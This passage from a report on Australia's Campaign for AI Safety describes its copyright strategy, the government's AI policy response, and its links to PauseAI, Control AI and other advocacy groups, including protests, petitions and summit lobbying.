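Google had used the Australian consultation to argue against copyright restrictions on training AI models. The campaign argued for them in its supplement on copyright, an odd subject for a group worried about extinction. The law firm Shine Lawyers added a separate supplement about legal remedies for people harmed by AI. The campaign also kept a list of copyright cases against AI laboratories and asked supporters to help promote "AI safety through legal action".

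This strategy is reasonable. If developers must pay for their training data or risk being sued over it, training becomes slower and more expensive, regardless of a judge's views on extinction risk. One forum reader liked the legal route because it could succeed without much public support. But copyright applies equally to dangerous and safe models, and a rich laboratory can buy licences and carry on, so the law may slow its smaller competitors more.

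The Parliament of South Australia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records the July motion to set up the committee. The committee reported on 14 November, according to the parliament. The local news site InDaily's coverage of the inquiry concentrated on how the public service used AI tools, according to the Campaign for AI Safety, whose own concerns were very different.

The campaign also had a letter for supporters to send to politicians. In July it asked for help updating the letter with recent sources and concrete proposals, and a volunteer, Harvey Kerrick, had made versions in other languages. The campaign's updates do not record how many people sent it. The open letter that urged Husic to recognise existential risks during the Australian consultation came from Australians for AI Safety, not from Samoylov's campaign.

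### What the Australian government did

The national consultation closed on 4 August 2023, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic said the government was considering mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. These might include testing before and after release, openness about the data behind a system, and training or certification for developers. He wanted most low-risk uses to continue "largely unimpeded". In the meantime, the government would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and voluntary labels for AI-generated material.

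This was regulation, which Samoylov had called for, but Husic's approach tied the rules to the setting in which a model was used. The same model might face strict rules in a hospital and almost none in a marketing department. Samoylov feared the capability itself, because he thought a sufficiently powerful model would be dangerous wherever people used it, and possibly before anyone released it. Rules about settings would therefore, in his view, come too late.

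The government later published a proposals paper asking how to define high-risk AI and how to make the guardrails compulsory, according to Research Australia, which responded to it. On 1 April 2026, the government replied to a Senate committee that had finished its inquiry into AI in November 2024. It said existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and online safety, would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks (Australian Government, 2026). It did not commit to the mandatory guardrails that Husic had been considering or propose a moratorium.

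The Australian government did commit AUD 29.8 million over four years to an Australian AI Safety Institute, which will test frontier AI models and advise ministers and regulators. The institute's work is closer to Samoylov's concern because it examines how capable and safe the models are, whatever their use. But the institute "will not be a regulator", so it can warn the government about a dangerous model but cannot stop anyone from building it.

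Samoylov had asked students for a treaty that would shut down large computing clusters, but the government wanted more data centres. In its 2026 reply, it boasted that Australia had attracted USD 6.7 billion of data centre investment in 2024, the second-highest total in the world, and promised to keep the country a leading destination for more.

On copyright, policy ended up close to what the campaign had argued for, though nothing links the outcome to the campaign's submission. The government said it was not considering an exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers copy protected works for training without permission. It presented this as giving Australian creators certainty.

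The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, sounded more urgent in a speech at Sydney University on 15 July 2026. He asked his audience to imagine that the world had limited social media a decade ago, when people first understood its power, and said the same choice now existed with AI. *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a petition by the activist group GetUp for a federal parliamentary inquiry into AI, quotes this passage.

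## Links with PauseAI and other groups, and what became of the campaign

The Campaign for AI Safety worked alongside other groups that wanted to slow or stop AI development, especially PauseAI, whose protests it publicised from June to October 2023. There is no record of a formal tie between the two. The campaign's last known newsletter went out shortly before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and there is no known announcement that it closed or merged. Other groups in Australia now make similar or milder demands.

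### PauseAI and the shared Slack

PauseAI is an international volunteer organisation, founded by Joep Meindertsma in 2023, that campaigns for a pause in the development of frontier AI. Haimes (2025) interviewed Will Petillo, the volunteer who helps new members find something to do, in *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*. Petillo said Meindertsma had started PauseAI because nobody was keeping up the pressure for a pause after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. When Petillo joined some months later, PauseAI was a Discord chat server where Meindertsma did some work and most other people chatted and offered moral support.

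The letter had asked for a six-month pause, but PauseAI wants one to last as long as necessary. It proposes an international treaty under which nobody could build general AI smarter than people without "a credible plan to ensure it is safe". That is close to what Samoylov wanted, though a credible plan is an easier condition to meet than the universal agreement in his treaty brief. PauseAI also avoids a fixed technical limit like his 500 million parameters, although a treaty would need some test that inspectors could apply. Petillo explained that PauseAI was deliberately vague because a limit on computing power could go out of date as developers found better algorithms or did more of the training in later stages.

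Petillo also responded to people who ask what researchers could achieve in a short pause. He argued that even five minutes would be valuable if governments really enforced it, because they would first have had to talk to each other, work out how to monitor compliance and win their voters' support. This is a good argument for trying to get a pause, but on this view the pause matters mainly as proof that governments can cooperate. The argument gives no reason to think that alignment researchers would solve their problem in that time.

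In spring 2023 Samoylov told subscribers about a new Slack workspace called "AGI Moratorium HQ", which had more than 160 "like-minded people doing different things". He did not say who ran it. The first invitation link posted on the Effective Altruism Forum admitted only people with an ea-maastricht.org email address, which suggests that someone from an effective altruism group in the Dutch city of Maastricht had set up the workspace. It gave moratorium supporters from different organisations a place to meet. The membership figure does not show how many of them did any work, and Petillo's memory of the early Discord server is a reason to treat it with caution.

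### The protests

The campaign's newsletters publicised these protests, among others:

| Date in 2023 | Place | Organiser | Target or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early June | Brussels, outside Microsoft's lobbying office | PauseAI | "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all" |
| By 29 June | Melbourne | Michael Huang, with a PauseAI press release | OpenAI's pursuit of superintelligence |
| 29 June | Parliament Square, London | PauseAI | A pause by Rishi Sunak's government |
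| 13 and 18 July | Foreign Office, London | PauseAI | A global pause on the largest training runs, through the UN Security Council |
| 11 August | The Hague | PauseAI | Not stated |
| 29 September | Meta's offices, San Francisco | Holly Elmore | Meta's release of model weights |
| 21 October | Several countries | PauseAI | Leaders should take AI risks seriously |
| 1 November | Bletchley Park | PauseAI | The AI safety summit |

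The Campaign for AI Safety did not claim to have organised any of these protests, but its wording became warmer over the summer. In early June it wrote about PauseAI and "their recent protest" in Brussels. Later that month it sent readers to PauseAI's press release on the Melbourne protest for "our demands for government intervention". The word "our" could mean that Samoylov or his helpers contributed to the demands, but the newsletter's writer may equally have copied PauseAI's text or simply felt part of the same movement.

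The evidence therefore shows publicity, and some volunteers probably helped both groups, since both were small and the campaign also promoted Greg Colbourn's petition. But there is no known record of anyone working for both organisations, of the campaign being a branch of PauseAI, or of the two sharing money.

The Campaign for AI Safety listed international protests on 21 October in San Francisco, London, Jerusalem, Brussels and The Hague, with locations in Italy and Germany still to be decided. None was in Australia, where the campaign was based, so its supporters there could not easily join. The campaign later directed readers to LinkedIn for highlights and gave no attendance figures.

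Elmore, a founder of PauseAI's American branch, was protesting against the publication of model weights, which could make a moratorium harder to enforce. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and once a company publishes them, nobody can recall the copies. Petillo told Haimes that PauseAI concentrates on large training runs because only a few companies, in a few places, can afford them, so a pause would need fewer people to cooperate than rules on every use of AI would. Published weights weaken that advantage because many more people can build on a powerful model without training one from scratch.

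According to Petillo, Elmore also believed that ordinary people could understand the danger and deserved a say. Samoylov had started from much the same belief. Petillo first joined PauseAI to argue with the group because he feared that protests would backfire. Forum critics had the same fear about Samoylov's outreach. Petillo stayed because he found more thought behind the protests than he had expected. This is one volunteer's impression and is little evidence of whether protests change policy.

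### Control AI and the Bletchley Park summit

Control AI, which ran the larger campaign in London, was only weeks old when the summit began. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's formation to October 2023. The group wanted to keep governments from endorsing "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise to add safety measures as their models become more capable. It argued that these policies sounded cautious but would let the companies go on scaling without real limits.

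The two groups had similar fears but campaigned differently. Samoylov used billboards to call for a pause on scaling, which the summit was never likely to agree to. Control AI also wanted strict limits on scaling and an international safety organisation, but it tried to influence the wording of the summit's closing statement as well, which was a smaller goal with a known date.

Control AI says that it succeeded, and lists among its achievements that Sunak would not use the term "responsible scaling" even when asked, that the closing statement endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies, and that Sunak gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk. It offers no evidence that its campaign caused any of this. The claim about the speech is the weakest, because Sunak had already promised in early June, four months before Control AI existed, to look into existential risk. The closing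 statement is a more plausible success, but nobody outside the negotiations can easily tell what it would have contained without the campaign.

Control AI also commissioned a YouGov poll with the kind of question Samoylov had left out of his own. In it, 60 per cent of British respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74 per cent thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities. The Campaign for AI Safety presented these figures as showing that the British public supported a moratorium, but didn't give the exact questions or the sample size. The figures are better evidence for his cause than any of Roy Morgan's Australian results. However, someone could oppose building AI smarter than humans and still accept OpenAI releasing a successor to GPT-4, which Samoylov wanted to prevent.

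Control AI then campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024, and has campaigned against the development of superintelligence since March 2025.

### The last known activity

The last known newsletter, which included the YouGov figures, went out between the protests of 21 October and the Bletchley Park protest of 1 November. The Campaign for AI Safety still seemed to expect to continue its work. It said it was updating its main policy document, asked supporters to suggest more government inquiries and invited them to help with the next submissions.

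Samoylov described an earlier version of a policy document, titled "Strong and appropriate regulation of advanced AI to protect humanity", in an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He and a few volunteers had written it as the campaign's list of demands. They aimed it mostly at Australian and American policymakers, and he did not expect it to be the last version. No record shows whether he finished the update promised in October.

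In March 2026, his forum profile showed one other comment, also undated, about paying artists and writers whose work AI companies use for training. He accepted that sharing out the revenue from image generators would bring them little at current prices, but said the payments might be meaningful if companies had to get creators' consent first and bargain with them, individually or as a group. He doesn't mention the campaign closing in either comment.

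The lack of an announcement is not very surprising. The campaign described itself as an unincorporated association, and such a group can usually stop when its members do, without being formally wound up. Lack of money is a plausible reason, since the campaign had little in the bank that June, but Samoylov is not known to have said why it stopped.

There is also no record that the campaign merged with another group, although the Existential Risk Observatory had similar aims and methods. According to Ben's Bites, Nirit Weiss-Blatt had criticised the two together for testing messages. The observatory's director, Otto Barten, later described work that resembled Samoylov's. He wrote that low public awareness was a major reason why laws to reduce AI risk failed, and that by the observatory's own measurements only about 15 per cent of Americans were aware of existential risk from AI. He was also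 promoting a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which governments would halt unsafe training once AI came close to escaping human control.

### Who campaigns in Australia now

PauseAI Australia makes the demand closest to Samoylov's. Its timeline, published by PauseAI, lists a February 2023 protest at a Melbourne event where Sam Altman was speaking. That date is probably wrong, because PauseAI grew out of a letter published in March, and the protest was probably the June one that Samoylov's campaign had publicised. If so, it is the nearest thing to a link between the two groups, though the timeline does not mention Samoylov or his campaign.

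In September 2025 PauseAI Australia submitted its own e-petition, EN7777, to the House of Representatives. It asked for a law requiring all future frontier AI systems to pass independent safety evaluations, and for Australia to push for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development until global safety mechanisms were in place. The petition was open for 30 days and collected 168 signatures, about two and a half times as many as Samoylov's. In December the industry minister declined to commit to either request and pointed to voluntary measures.

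The House has 150 seats, so 168 signatures come to about one per member. Petillo told Haimes that when PauseAI's lobbyist in Washington asked policymakers what would make them lead on the issue, one said that ten letters from constituents within a week would shift their opinion. The story is second-hand and the policymaker made no firm promise, but it suggests that a small group might achieve more by concentrating its supporters' letters on a few politicians than by collecting signatures across a country.

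According to PauseAI, emails from PauseAI Australia volunteers and a question at a town hall meeting prompted five politicians to sign the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement in December 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. In July 2025, a PauseAI volunteer also went to the Australian Federal Police, alleging that OpenAI might have broken the law on biological weapons, but the group reports no answer.

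For its largest petition, in February 2026, PauseAI Australia joined groups in 14 other countries in asking delegates to an AI summit in India to put safety first. The group's *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* says that economic interests had sidelined safety at the previous summit, in Paris. PauseAI reported 2,000 signatures, and the petition's page has since shown 4,977. Only 70 of the signatures came through the Australian campaign, whose newsletter had 70 subscribers in January.

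Australians for AI Safety asks for less and has attracted more prominent supporters. It launched in July 2023, during the consultation to which Samoylov's campaign also responded, and the advocacy group Good Ancestors Policy coordinated it, according to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023). In its first letter, the group asked for recognition of existential risk, more support for AI safety research in Australian universities, and global agreements that took longer-term risks into account. Its spokesman, Greg Sadler, said the signatories were not alarmist and wanted safety to be "part of the mix", the group reported. It has no known shared staff or organisational link with Samoylov's campaign.

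Before the 2025 federal election, the group called for an Australian AI Safety Institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, in a letter whose signatories included the philosopher Toby Ord. Good Ancestors explained that it had based the requests on "what can realistically be achieved" in Australia, and they did not include a moratorium. The group also published a scorecard of candidates' positions in each electorate. In May the letter went to Tim Ayres on his first day as industry minister, with hundreds of signatories, according to Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025).

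The government has since funded the institute but has not committed to the guardrails. Campaigners can claim only part of the credit, because Australia had already promised an institute at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the letter was a request to keep that promise. The institute is also one of PauseAI Australia's three main policy goals, along with the guardrails and a treaty.
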